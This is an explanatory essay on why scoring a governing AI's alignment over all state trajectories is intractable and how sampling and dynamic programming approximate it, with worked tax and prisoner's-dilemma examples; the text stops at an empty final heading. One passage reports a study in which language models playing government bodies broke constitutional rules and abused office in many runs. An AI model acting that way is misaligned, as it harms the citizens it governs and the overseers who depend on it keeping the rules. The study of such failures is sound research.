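# Measuring a Governing AI System's Alignment over All State Trajectories: Why It Is Intractable and How It Is Approximated

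## What it means to score a system over all trajectories

A governing AI system is a program that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting a tax rate or sharing out water in a dry year. It is aligned to the extent that its decisions lead to futures that fit what the people living with them consider good. Some researchers have tried to express this as a number by following the society along every course events could take, scoring each course, and combining the scores. But a society can take a great many courses, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) wrote in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* that one such number, defined a few years earlier by a group around Carles Sierra at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, is "intractable in most realistic settings". Whether it is intractable depends on what one wants to know about all those futures.

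The matter is still mostly theoretical. According to *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), governments so far use AI in narrow administrative jobs such as procurement and compliance. The reason for wanting a measure early is that, to Berdoz and Wattenhofer's knowledge, every existing one works after the fact, counting a system as aligned until somebody catches it misbehaving. They think this is too late for a program that sets taxes, since the harm from a single bad decision could outweigh everything gained from using the program.

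### A town and its tax rate

In a simple example, a small town's council sets the tax rate once a year at 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A *state* is a full description of the town at one moment, including what each household owns, what the treasury holds, and anything else that affects what happens next. Setting the rate is an *action*. Over the following year, people earn, spend and pay taxes, trade goes well or badly, and the town moves to a new state. This step is a *transition*. A *trajectory*, or path, is a sequence of states with the actions that link them, and the *horizon* is the number of years it covers. The council's *policy* is its rule for choosing a rate in each state, such as 30 per cent when the treasury is nearly empty and 20 per cent otherwise.

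Computer scientists call this arrangement a Markov decision process, which assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. This can be a strong assumption about a town, but a modeller can often make it true by adding information to the state. For example, if families move away in the year after three consecutive years of 30 per cent tax, the state has to include a count of the latest consecutive high-tax years, from zero to three, and the model may need up to four times as many states.

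Nobody knows the true chances of each possible town next year, given this year's town and rate. A *world model* estimates them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a government's job, in theory, as predicting what each course of action would do to society, then selecting the one with the most welfare. The world model is used for the prediction. Without one, the government would have to try each rate in each state many times and observe the results, which is expensive and, for critical decisions, can be impossible.

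A *state score* measures how far a state promotes a value such as equality. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use scores from −1, for a state that strongly opposes the value, to 1, for a state that strongly promotes it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer combine residents' own satisfaction with each state into one figure for the society's welfare. Either way, someone still has to choose how to combine the state scores along a path into one score for the path. Montes and Sierra use only the last state's score, and mention the average or the minimum along the path as other options.

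The tax rate is an action for the council and a *norm* for the residents, meaning a rule that changes where their own actions lead. In the standard example, from *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), a person who receives a salary keeps all of it without taxes but only four fifths of it under a 20 per cent income tax, so the same event leads to a different state. Sierra and colleagues score the norm, whereas Berdoz and Wattenhofer score the policy of the agent that takes the decisions.

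### The average over a policy's trajectories

For a given policy π and a starting state s, the measure that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use is

$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,W(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here W is the society's welfare in a state, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number below 1 that makes each later year count for less. The sum is the total discounted welfare along one trajectory. The symbol 𝔼 means the average of this sum over all trajectories that the policy can produce from s, weighted by their probability. The result is the policy's *expected discounted welfare*.

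Suppose that the council always sets 20 per cent, that trade goes well in any year with probability 0.6, that welfare is 0.8 after a good year and 0.3 after a bad one, and that γ is 0.9. Two years ahead there are four trajectories:

| Trade in the two years | Probability | Discounted welfare | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | 0.36 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.547 |
| good, bad | 0.24 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.07 | 0.257 |
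| bad, good | 0.24 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02 | 0.245 |
| bad, bad | 0.16 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 | 0.091 |

The products add up to 1.14, the expected discounted welfare over a horizon of two years.

Discounting keeps the infinite sum in the formula manageable. With γ at 0.9, the weights of all future years add up to 10, and the years after the fiftieth make up about half a per cent of that. But someone has to choose γ, and people discount the future differently. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an AI agent that acts for several people, each with their own discount factor, and adds up each person's benefits using that person's factor. Ten more years of waiting shrink a benefit to about a tenth for a resident with a factor of 0.8, and to about three quarters for one with 0.97. A council that uses one common γ has already decided between these residents'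 preferences before it computes anything. Sierra and colleagues suggest that one may instead want to give distant states more weight, because the distant future might be more important.

### How "not efficient" became "intractable"

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* points out that researchers on norms and values often use a function that gives the degree to which a norm promotes a value, but typically neglect to formalise it. The paper names Sierra's group as an exception. The group's framework, which dates from 2019, defines a norm's alignment as the average change in preference over all transitions of all paths that remain possible under the norm. Sierra and colleagues wrote that computing this average "is not an efficient approach" and proposed sampling some of the paths at random. They also suggested capping the length of the paths.

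In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restated the definition in terms of Markov decision processes. In a footnote, they call the calculation in large processes "intractable due to combinatorial path enumeration". They are more cautious in their section on limitations, where they doubt that anyone can list all the paths in a large state space and say that the computational difficulty of finding the degree of alignment "remains a matter of debate". Berdoz and Wattenhofer, in a paper submitted in November 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also call the measure intractable, because "it must be computed over all possible state trajectories". They make this claim in one sentence of their related-work section, citing Sierra and colleagues. They do not cite Barez and Torr. Neither paper includes a proof that the measure is intractable.

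Calling a problem "intractable" is a stronger claim than calling one procedure "not efficient," because it means that no procedure can solve the problem efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts intractable problems with those that an efficient algorithm can solve in practice. A large number of trajectories is not enough to show that a problem is intractable, since there may be a way to solve it without going through them all. The table above gives a score of 1.14 by listing every trajectory, but the average welfare in each year is 0.6, and 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 is also 1.14. Over fifty years, the table would need more than a quadrillion rows, while the sum would need only fifty terms. The example is deliberately simple, since the odds of good trade never change and the council never reacts to anything, but it shows that a quantity can depend on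 every trajectory and still be computed without listing them.

The reference to all trajectories doesn't set the older measure apart either, because Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula is also an average over all trajectories. They get around the difficulty by estimating from samples, much as Sierra and colleagues had proposed. The most charitable reading of their sentence is that it concerns exact computation by enumeration. On that reading it is correct and, if anything, too mild, since they hold that most natural state spaces are infinite, and an infinite enumeration never finishes.

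A related problem has been proven intractable, which may have made the claim seem plausible. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, report that designing rules in advance for a society of software agents is provably intractable in general, and that reasonable restrictions make it much easier. That result concerns the search for good norms, which is a different problem from scoring norms that somebody has already written.

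### When the system breaks the norms

According to Sierra and colleagues, a system's alignment "will be dictated by the norms the system follows". Focusing on norms is practical because, as Montes and Sierra explain in their 2022 paper, whoever runs a shared platform often can't access the inner workings of the programs that others bring to it, but can still write the rules. The original model also avoids the problem of rule-breaking by assuming that, of the agents' actions, only those that comply with the rules change the state of the world.

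The assumption is harmless where a designer can make violations impossible. Montes and Sierra call norms that cannot be violated *regimented*. *HAVA* (2025) describes one way to build them, which is to replace any action outside the permitted set with the closest permitted action before it reaches the environment. Tax norms are seldom regimented, since residents can hide income and a council can ignore the rules on spending. Norms that agents can disobey, perhaps at the risk of a fine, are *non-regimented*. Montes and Sierra's 2021 paper includes tax evaders, but they evade out of fixed habit, and the paper does not model how an agent would decide whether to obey.

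This matters because some systems seem to break the same rules far more often than others. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru gave language models the roles of government bodies, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three stylised constitutions, and had a separate model judge the transcripts for rule-breaking and abuse of office. Under the constitution with the most distributed authority, at least one such failure occurred in 10 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in every run with Qwen3.5-4b, a small open model. The rate also varied with the constitution, from 30 to 87.5 per cent for GPT-5-mini. These rates don't predict how often a system would fail in a real ministry, because the settings are artificial, one flagged passage makes a whole run count as a failure, and each percentage appears to come from about ten runs. Even so, the difference between 10 and 100 per cent under identical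 rules is hard to attribute to noise, and a score based only on the rules would be the same for both models.

A score for norms can differ from a score for the system even when the system always obeys them. A law that caps the tax at 30 per cent permits all three of the council's rates, so two law-abiding councils can lead the town to quite different states. Montes and Sierra accept this when they write that the norms and the agents' decision-making together determine each transition. Scoring the system therefore also requires its policy, which is how it chooses among permitted actions and how often it takes forbidden ones. The formula above averages over this policy.

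### Four tasks in one phrase

"Over all possible state trajectories" can describe four tasks. They differ in difficulty, which depends on factors such as the number of states, the form of the world model and the acceptable error.

The most literal approach is to list every trajectory. If each year the council can choose any of its three rates and trade can go well or badly, the number of trajectories grows sixfold every year. There are 60,466,176 after ten years and about 3.7 quadrillion after twenty.

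Averaging produces a single number, like the 1.14 above. Computing it requires the probability of each transition under a fixed policy, and any error in the world model affects the result. But an approximate average is still useful. A council that knows its expected discounted welfare is 1.14, give or take 0.02, has most of the information it wanted.

Judging whether a system governs well requires comparing its score with the best score any policy could achieve. A score of 1.14 is excellent in a town where no policy could exceed 1.15, but poor where another policy would reach 1.8. The comparison therefore includes policies that nobody has ever run. With only a hundred states and three rates, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign a rate to each state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer take on this comparison when they seek a policy that, with high probability, is within a chosen margin of the best.

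A resident may also care that the treasury never runs out of money, whatever happens. This requires a guarantee about every trajectory. If one trajectory in a million ends in ruin, the guarantee is false, even though expected welfare hardly changes. Any possible ruinous trajectory refutes the guarantee, however improbable it is. Drawing trajectories at random and finding them all harmless doesn't prove it, no matter how many are drawn, unless they cover every possibility.

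## Listing and sampling every path of a repeated game

The measure that Berdoz and Wattenhofer called intractable has a short definition. Sierra and colleagues start from preferences between pairs of states. For a given person and a given value, such as equality, a function Prf(s, s′) takes two states and returns a number from −1 to 1. The number is positive if the person prefers s′ to s, negative if the person prefers s, and 0 if neither is better. The alignment of a norm with the value is then

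$$\mathrm{Algn}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}(p_{d-1},p_{d})}{\sum_{p}|p|}$$

Here p runs over all paths that can occur under the norm, |p| is the number of transitions in a path, and p with index d is the state after the path's d-th transition. The numerator adds up the changes on every transition of every path, and the denominator counts the transitions. A score of 0.1 means the average transition makes things better by 0.1, and a negative score means the norm is misaligned with the value. Subtracting one norm's score from another's compares the two norms.

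### Infinitely many paths, all with equal weight

The formula has no value when there are infinitely many paths. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, try to rule this out by assuming that every path is finite, but that isn't enough. Two players who can always play another round have 4 paths of one round, 16 of two rounds and 64 of three. Each path is finite, but there are infinitely many of them. The denominator is then infinite, the numerator is an infinite sum whose terms can have either sign, and their ratio is undefined. Fixing the length of the paths, which both papers also recommend, solves the problem if the starting state is fixed and each state has finitely many transitions.

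The formula also gives every path of a given length the same weight. Suppose a council can renew a contract, after which only one thing can happen, or cancel it, after which nine things can happen. Nine of the ten paths begin with cancellation, so cancellation gets nine tenths of the weight even if the council almost always renews. A modeller can increase the weight of an outcome just by describing it in more detail, since splitting one state into two creates more paths.

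Sierra and colleagues call equal weighting of paths an initial proposal and accept that it is unrealistic, because norms make some states more likely than others and agents rarely choose evenly between their options. They suggest giving improbable paths less weight when the probabilities are known. They also write that they treat all transitions as equally likely, which is slightly different from treating all paths as equally likely. In the contract example, it would give renewal half of the weight instead of a tenth. A program that samples paths by starting at the first state and picking each transition at random uses this second weighting, so its estimate can differ from the formula's result. The two weightings agree when every round has the same number of possible outcomes, as in Sierra and colleagues' example game.

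### Two rounds by hand

The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players A and B choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 6 each, and if both defect, they get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A state is the wealth each player has accumulated so far.

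Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, an "incremental" tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a tax of one third on every gain.

| Gain in a round before tax | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the incremental tax | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After the one-third tax | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The players never get the revenue back, so a tax in this model can make them more equal only by making at least one of them poorer.

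Let x and y be the two players' wealth, and define inequality as |x − y| divided by the larger of x and y. Inequality is 0 when the players have the same amount and 1 when only one of them has nothing. Under the simplest of the paper's four readings of equality, the preference for a transition is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it. Both players start with 0, which makes the formula 0/0, so it is natural to set inequality to 0 there, since the players are equal.

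Now suppose that A always cooperates, B does either, and they play two rounds without tax. There are four paths:

| B's two actions | Wealth (A, B) after round 1 | Wealth after round 2 | Change in round 1 | Change in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 | 12, 12 | 0 | 0 |
| cooperate, defect | 6, 6 | 6, 15 | 0 | −0.6 |
| defect, cooperate | 0, 9 | 6, 15 | −1 | +0.4 |
| defect, defect | 0, 9 | 0, 18 | −1 | 0 |

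The changes add up to −2.2. Dividing by the eight transitions gives a score of −0.275. Under the incremental tax, the two middle paths end with 3 for A and 7 for B, an inequality of 4/7, or about 0.571, instead of 0.6. The total is then about −2.143 and the score is about −0.268. The one-third tax multiplies everyone's wealth by two thirds and leaves the ratios unchanged, so its score is also −0.275. The incremental tax scores highest and the other two tie. Sierra and colleagues report the same ranking for ten rounds.

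The two middle paths have the same total, −0.6, although they pass through different states. The inequality after the first round enters the sum twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. However many rounds there are, only the inequality at the end remains. A path's total is therefore never below −1, and because it is divided by the number of rounds, the score approaches 0 as the game gets longer. With ten rounds, the exact scores are −0.0590 without tax, −0.0564 with the incremental tax and −0.0590 with the one-third tax. The cap on path length therefore affects what the score means as well as how much computing time it takes.

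B's behavior affects the score here much more than the choice of tax does. If B defected nine times out of ten instead of half the time, the two-round score without tax would fall from −0.275 to −0.459, while switching to the incremental tax never improves the score by as much as 0.01. The ranking of the two policies is more reliable than their scores, because for any sequence of actions by B, the incremental tax leaves the players at least as equal as no tax does. It therefore scores at least as well however the paths are weighted.

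The comparison also assumes that B acts the same way under every tax. Defecting against a player who cooperates earns B an extra 3 without tax, 2 under the one-third tax and 1 under the incremental tax. A player who responded to incentives might defect less often under the incremental tax, and the model would not capture this benefit. It might also leave out a drawback, because mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection under that tax. Sierra and colleagues have players choose at random from the available actions instead of following strategies.

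Montes and Sierra's 2020 paper does vary the strategies. It uses the same game without taxes and scores each new state for equality with a formula based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The score reached its maximum of 1 when both players always cooperated or both always defected. When A played tit-for-tat, copying B's previous action, the score hardly depended on how often B cooperated. The rules were the same in all these runs, so the differences in the score came entirely from the players' behavior.

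### Four readings of equality

People disagree about what equality requires, and Sierra and colleagues give A four possible readings of it. The first is the one above. Under the second, A values equality only if its own gain isn't lower, and the formula multiplies A's proportional gain in wealth by one minus the new inequality. Under the third, A values its own gain only if equality isn't lower, although the formula takes half the difference between A's proportional gain and B's. Under the fourth, only A's proportional gain counts.

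For each reading, they ranked the three taxes in games of ten rounds, fixing one player's action and letting the other choose at random. In the version of the results Sierra and colleagues published, the rankings are as follows:

| Reading | A cooperates, B random | A defects, B random | A random, B cooperates | A random, B defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equality | incremental first | incremental first | incremental first | incremental first |
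| 2. Equality, if A gains no less | tie | tie | tie | incremental first |
| 3. A's gain, if equality is no lower | tie | tie | tie | incremental first |
| 4. A's gain | no tax, then one-third, then incremental | contradictory signs | tie | no tax and incremental tie, one-third last |

"Incremental first" means that the incremental tax ranks first and the other two taxes tie behind it. A final row covers games in which both players choose at random, where the taxes tie on every reading. The paper interprets these results to mean that strong supporters of equality favour the incremental tax whatever the players do, while moderate supporters have no favourite unless B always defects and so gets ahead.

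The game is small enough to check these rankings exactly. If both players start with nothing, as Montes and Sierra specify, the whole first row is correct, but several other entries do not follow from the printed formulas. For example, on the fourth reading with A cooperating, A gets either nothing or a fixed amount (6, 3 or 4, depending on the tax) in each round. The formula depends only on the ratio of a gain to total wealth, so this amount cancels and the three taxes must tie, but the paper reports a strict order. The same argument rules out the reported order on the fourth reading when B always defects, and a similar one rules out the order on the third.

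The paper also reports two ties where the computed scores differ. On the second reading, a game in which A always defects has exactly the same score as one in which B always defects. Over two rounds, each game scores 0.344 without tax and 0.366 with the incremental tax, but the paper reports a tie in the first game and a win for the incremental tax in the second. When both players choose at random, the first reading gives −0.231 without tax and −0.205 with the incremental tax over two rounds, so the incremental tax still comes first. The paper reports a tie here and explains it by saying that random play leads to an egalitarian society. The two players do come out equal on average, but on most individual paths one of them ends up ahead.

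A starting wealth slightly above zero would produce the two orders reported for the fourth reading. It would also break some of the ties in the table, so it can't be the whole explanation. The paper reports rankings but not scores, and doesn't define how close two scores had to be to count as a tie.

### From a million paths to 121 states

Sierra and colleagues estimated their scores by sampling 20,000 paths for games of ten rounds. In 16 of the 17 rows of their results, one player's action is fixed and the other has two options in each round, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. They drew each of these paths about twenty times on average, when listing every path once would have given the exact answer. Only the row in which both players choose freely has more paths than samples, with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, and an ordinary computer can list those too.

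Longer games have too many paths to list. A fifty-round game with two free players has about 10³⁰. But many of these paths lead to the same state and have the same possible futures from then on, so those futures need to be worked out only once for each state. In the two-round game, the paths "cooperate, defect" and "defect, cooperate" both lead to 6 for A and 15 for B, so a third round would need only one calculation for both.

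This can be turned into a procedure that works backwards from the end of the game. Let V with index h be the average total change in preference over the next h rounds, starting from state s. With no rounds left it is 0. Otherwise,

$$V_h(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s'}\left[\mathrm{Prf}(s,s')+V_{h-1}(s')\right]$$

where the sum runs over the m transitions that lead out of s. Each term is the change in the next round plus the average total still to come. The alignment score is the value at the starting state, divided by the number of rounds. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure *dynamic programming*.

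For the two-round game without tax, the calculation starts with the states that have one round left. From 6, 6 the next change is either 0 or −0.6, which averages −0.3. From 0, 9 the next change is either +0.4 or 0, which averages 0.2. At the start, B either cooperates, for a total of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, or defects, for a total of −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The average of these totals is −0.55, and dividing by two rounds gives −0.275, as before.

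The saving comes from the small number of states. When A always cooperates, both players' wealth depends only on how many times B has defected. After ten rounds, B has defected between 0 and 10 times, so the 1,024 paths end in 11 states.

When both players are free, a player's untaxed gain in any round is 3, plus 6 if the other player cooperates, minus 3 if the player cooperates. Wealth then depends only on how many times each player has cooperated. After ten rounds, each player has 11 possible counts, which gives 121 states (only 66 under the incremental tax). The procedure examines 1,540 transitions in total, while following every path separately would mean examining more than ten million.

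| Rounds, both players free, no tax | Paths | States at the end | Transitions in the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 121 | 1,540 |
| 50 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2,601 | 171,700 |

So a laptop can compute the all-paths score for this game exactly, even though the score is an average over more paths than anyone could list. The work grows with the number of states and transitions, and extra rounds add work only by adding states and transitions.

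Paths can be merged if what happens next depends only on the present state and the score is a sum of terms that each depend on a single transition. Tit-for-tat breaks the first condition if the state records only wealth. Montes and Sierra let A open with either action, so the players can reach 9, 9 after two rounds with A defecting first and B second, or the reverse. A copies B's last action, so it will defect next in the first case and cooperate in the second. Adding B's last action to the state fixes this and at most doubles the number of states. Scoring each path by how much the preferences fluctuate along it, an alternative that Sierra and colleagues mention, would break the second condition. The procedure would then have to keep more information about the path so far.

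The procedure can easily handle states with different numbers of transitions, as in the contract example. To weight all paths equally, as the formula does, it weights each transition by the number of paths that continue from the state it leads to. To use real probabilities, it weights each transition by its probability instead of taking a simple average.

### What 20,000 samples can tell apart

Sampling is still useful when there are too many states to merge into a manageable list, and its accuracy can be calculated in advance. A *concentration bound* limits the probability that a sample average lies far from the true average. The best known is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. As Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, states it, if n independent random quantities each lie between limits aᵢ and bᵢ, and S is their sum, then

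$$P\left(|S-\mathbb{E}[S]|\geq t\right)\leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^{2}}{\sum_{i}(b_i-a_i)^{2}}\right)$$

For an average of n sampled paths, let R be the width of the range in which every path's score must lie. Setting t to nε makes the right-hand side 2 exp(−2nε²/R²), where ε is the error in the average. Requiring this to be 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=R\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

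The preferences lie between −1 and 1, so their average along a path does too, and R is 2. With 20,000 sampled paths, the error is at most about 0.019 with at least 95 per cent probability. With the 10,000 paths in Montes and Sierra's study, that bound is about 0.027.

This formula doesn't include the number of paths or states, so a sample of 20,000 would be just as accurate for the fifty-round game with its 10³⁰ paths, as long as the range stayed the same. But making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples.

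The inequality applies to whole paths because the program draws them independently. It doesn't apply to the 200,000 individual transitions in the 20,000 paths, because a transition's effect on inequality depends on what happened earlier in the same path. Treating the transitions as independent would wrongly give an error of only 0.006.

In the ten-round game where A always cooperates, the scores of the first two taxes differ by only about 0.0026, so an error of 0.019 is too large to separate them. Guaranteeing an error of at most half the difference for each score would take about 4.4 million samples, more than four thousand times the number of paths in the game.

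But R can be much smaller than 2 if we know more about the score. On the first reading of equality the changes cancel, so a path's total lies between −1 and 0. Dividing by ten rounds gives a score between −0.1 and 0, so R is 0.1. The error then falls to just under 0.001. Errors that small can change the difference between two scores by at most about 0.002, so the sample was large enough to find the true order of the two taxes after all. The 95 per cent applies to each score separately, so the probability that both are within their limits is at least 90 per cent.

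An even better way to compare norms is to play the same random actions under both taxes and average the differences, which gives a much smaller error for the same number of games. In this game, the difference on any path is between 0 and 0.003, so the error with 20,000 pairs is about 0.00003.

These limits also help to judge the odd entries in Sierra and colleagues' results. Sampling error could make an exact tie look like an order, as on the fourth reading, but it is a poor explanation for the false ties. When both players choose at random, the true gap on the first reading is more than 0.004 over ten rounds, larger than the 0.0026 gap that had been detected elsewhere with the same sample size. In the game where A always defects, the gap on the second reading is about 0.025, and a tolerance wide enough to call that a tie would also have hidden the 0.0026 difference. Perhaps the program that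 produced the rankings differed from the printed formulas or started from a different state. Neither listing nor sampling prevents such errors, but a reader can check the rankings against a list of 1,024 paths.

### The same score in a Markov decision process

Barez and Torr restated the definition in terms of Markov decision processes. Their model still consists of states, actions and transitions, and each action in a state leads to exactly one next state. The definition includes no probabilities, which they list as a limitation. For simplicity, they assume that all paths are equally likely, and they suggest that later versions could use path probabilities that reflect both the environment and the agent's policy.

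Sierra and colleagues pool the transitions of all paths and divide the sum of their changes by the number of transitions. Barez and Torr average the changes within each path and then average across paths. The two methods give the same result when all paths have the same length, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose one path ends after a single disastrous step with a change of −1, and another continues for nine steps with no change. Pooling the ten transitions gives −0.1, whereas averaging the two paths gives −0.5. Pooling gives short paths little weight, which is a drawback if they are short because something went badly wrong.

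Their example is a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. They compare the norms "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe" by how well each aligns with safety. Moving from safe to unsafe lowers the preference by 0.2, and moving from unsafe to an accident lowers it by 0.4. The slow norm scores 0, because the car stays safe throughout. For the fast norm, they mention four paths and give a score of around −0.22.

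Here they do attach probabilities to the transitions, although the definition has no place for them. Driving fast leads from safe to unsafe with probability 0.8 and from unsafe to an accident with probability 0.6. They don't say what happens otherwise. If the car simply stays in its present state, and keeps driving fast when unsafe, there are indeed four paths of two steps:

| Path | Total change | Probability |
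|---|---|---|
| safe, safe, safe | 0 | 0.04 |
| safe, safe, unsafe | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| safe, unsafe, unsafe | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| safe, unsafe, accident | −0.6 | 0.48 |

With equal weights the score is −0.125, and with the probabilities it is −0.192. Neither matches −0.22, but both show the fast norm to be worse for safety, as Barez and Torr conclude. Equal weighting considerably understates the fast norm's danger, because it counts the accident as one path in four when it happens almost half the time. The slow norm's score of 0 also leaves out some risk, since Barez and Torr give a slow car a 0.9 probability of staying safe.

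Barez and Torr do not use the sampling method from Sierra and colleagues. But for a finite process with known transitions and a fixed horizon, the backward procedure computes their score without listing any paths. The car has three states, so even a horizon of a thousand steps would need only a few thousand small calculations. When all paths have the same length, the number of calculations is roughly the horizon times the number of transitions in the model. They do not say how many transitions a realistic society would need, where each additional fact about the world can double the number of states.

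## Exact scoring in a town described by yes-or-no facts

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has few states because two counts, of how often each player has cooperated, are enough to describe each one. A town takes far more information to describe. If we use n yes-or-no facts, such as whether the treasury is in debt or whether the bridge is open, each combination of answers is a state, so there are 2ⁿ states. Thirty facts give about a billion states, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*.

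### One equation for each state

The smallest town of this kind has one fact: whether the treasury is solvent. Under the council's policy, a solvent treasury is still solvent a year later with probability 0.9, and an insolvent one recovers with probability 0.5. Welfare is 0.8 in a solvent year and 0.3 in an insolvent one, and the discount factor is 0.9. This town has infinitely many trajectories, but nobody has to follow them to find its expected discounted welfare. If V is the score from a given starting state, then

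$$V(\text{solvent})=0.9\,[0.8+0.9\,V(\text{solvent})]+0.1\,[0.3+0.9\,V(\text{insolvent})]$$

$$V(\text{insolvent})=0.5\,[0.8+0.9\,V(\text{solvent})]+0.5\,[0.3+0.9\,V(\text{insolvent})]$$

Each line adds next year's welfare to the discounted score from then on, averaged over the two possible states next year. Solving these equations gives a score of about 7.22 if the town starts solvent and 6.91 if it starts insolvent.

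A larger town has one such equation for each state. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that computers can solve sets of linear equations in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of equations. A billion equations would take a lot of computation to solve, but the answers would fit in about 8 gigabytes. A town described by 300 facts has 2^300 states, which is too many answers to store.

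The description of the town can still be short. Suppose each fact next year depends only on the tax rate and on three of this year's facts. Three facts have eight combinations, so each fact needs at most eight probabilities per tax rate, and 7,200 numbers are enough to describe a town with 300 facts and three rates. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) calls a description like this *propositional*, and one that lists every state *flat*. Complexity theorists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, so solving one equation per state is efficient for a flat description but exponentially slow for a propositional one.

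This doesn't yet show that scoring is hard, because there might be a shortcut. If the 300 facts change independently of each other, and welfare is a sum with one term for each fact, then the town's score is the sum of 300 scores, one per fact. Each comes from two equations, like the treasury's, so 600 equations replace 2³⁰⁰. We need a proof to show that no such shortcut works in general.

### The best policy, with and without a full view

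Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied the problem of finding the best policy in a flat description. Polynomial-time algorithms already existed for finite horizons, discounted infinite horizons and long-run averages. The backward procedure for scoring can pick the best rate in each state as it goes, which avoids comparing the policies one by one.

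Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that all three versions are *complete* for P, the class of problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. This means that each version is in P and that every other problem in P can be turned into it with little computation. Sharing the work among many processors therefore probably won't make solving them much faster. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, add that large problems still need more practical algorithms, even though they can be solved efficiently in theory.

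The search becomes harder if the council can't see the whole state. Suppose it sees tax receipts but not what the residents own. The best rate may then depend on the whole record of past receipts, and the number of possible records multiplies every year. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this version PSPACE-complete for finite horizons. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Few researchers doubt that PSPACE contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

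### Scoring a single year is as hard as counting

Scoring a given policy is a smaller task than finding the best one. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk state it as a yes-or-no question. Given a description of a world, a plan no larger than that description, and a threshold θ, does the plan reach a goal state with probability greater than θ? In their example, the goal is to build a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time, and building the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging twice and then building therefore succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

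This question is in P when the description is flat. When the description is propositional and the plan has no loops, they proved the question complete for PP (*probabilistic polynomial time*). A problem is in PP if some fast program that tosses coins answers yes on more than half of all coin sequences when the right answer is yes, and on at most half when it is no. The majority can exceed half by as little as one sequence in 2³⁰⁰, so running the program a few thousand times may not show which answer is right. PP contains NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and is contained in PSPACE.

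The proof starts from MAJSAT, the PP-complete problem of deciding whether more than half of all ways of making a logical formula's variables true or false satisfy it. For example, the formula "(harvest or bridge) and (harvest or mill)" can be turned into a town where three coin tosses decide whether next year's harvest is good, the bridge is open and the mill is running. The town has food if the harvest is good or the bridge is open, and wages if the harvest is good or the mill is running. Its residents are content if the town has both.

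The residents are content in five of the eight equally likely outcomes: the four with a good harvest, and the one in which the harvest fails but the bridge and the mill both work. The probability is 5/8, so the answer to MAJSAT is yes. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses becomes a town with about 1,300 facts, which is still a short description. But computing the exact probability that its residents are content amounts to counting how many of the 2³⁰⁰ assignments satisfy the formula, and no known algorithm can do this efficiently for every formula.

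We can use this town to give the missing argument that the all-paths measure of Sierra and colleagues is intractable. Let the preference for moving from the present state to next year's state be 1 if the residents end up content and 0 otherwise. Each outcome is a path with one transition, and all paths have equal weight, so the alignment score is 5/8.

The argument also applies to expected discounted welfare, the measure that Berdoz and Wattenhofer prefer. Suppose that the town stays as it is after the first year, with a welfare of 1 if its residents are content and 0 if not. With a discount factor of 0.9, the score is 10 × 5/8 = 6.25. So if exact scoring is intractable for the older measure, it is for the newer one too. Both conclusions assume that P and PP are different, which almost everyone believes but nobody has proved.

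This example covers a single year and gives the council only one possible action, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the facts combine. Seeing only part of the state doesn't raise the complexity class. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports that scoring a partly observed process over finitely many steps, under a policy with a short description, is also PP-complete.

### One very long trajectory

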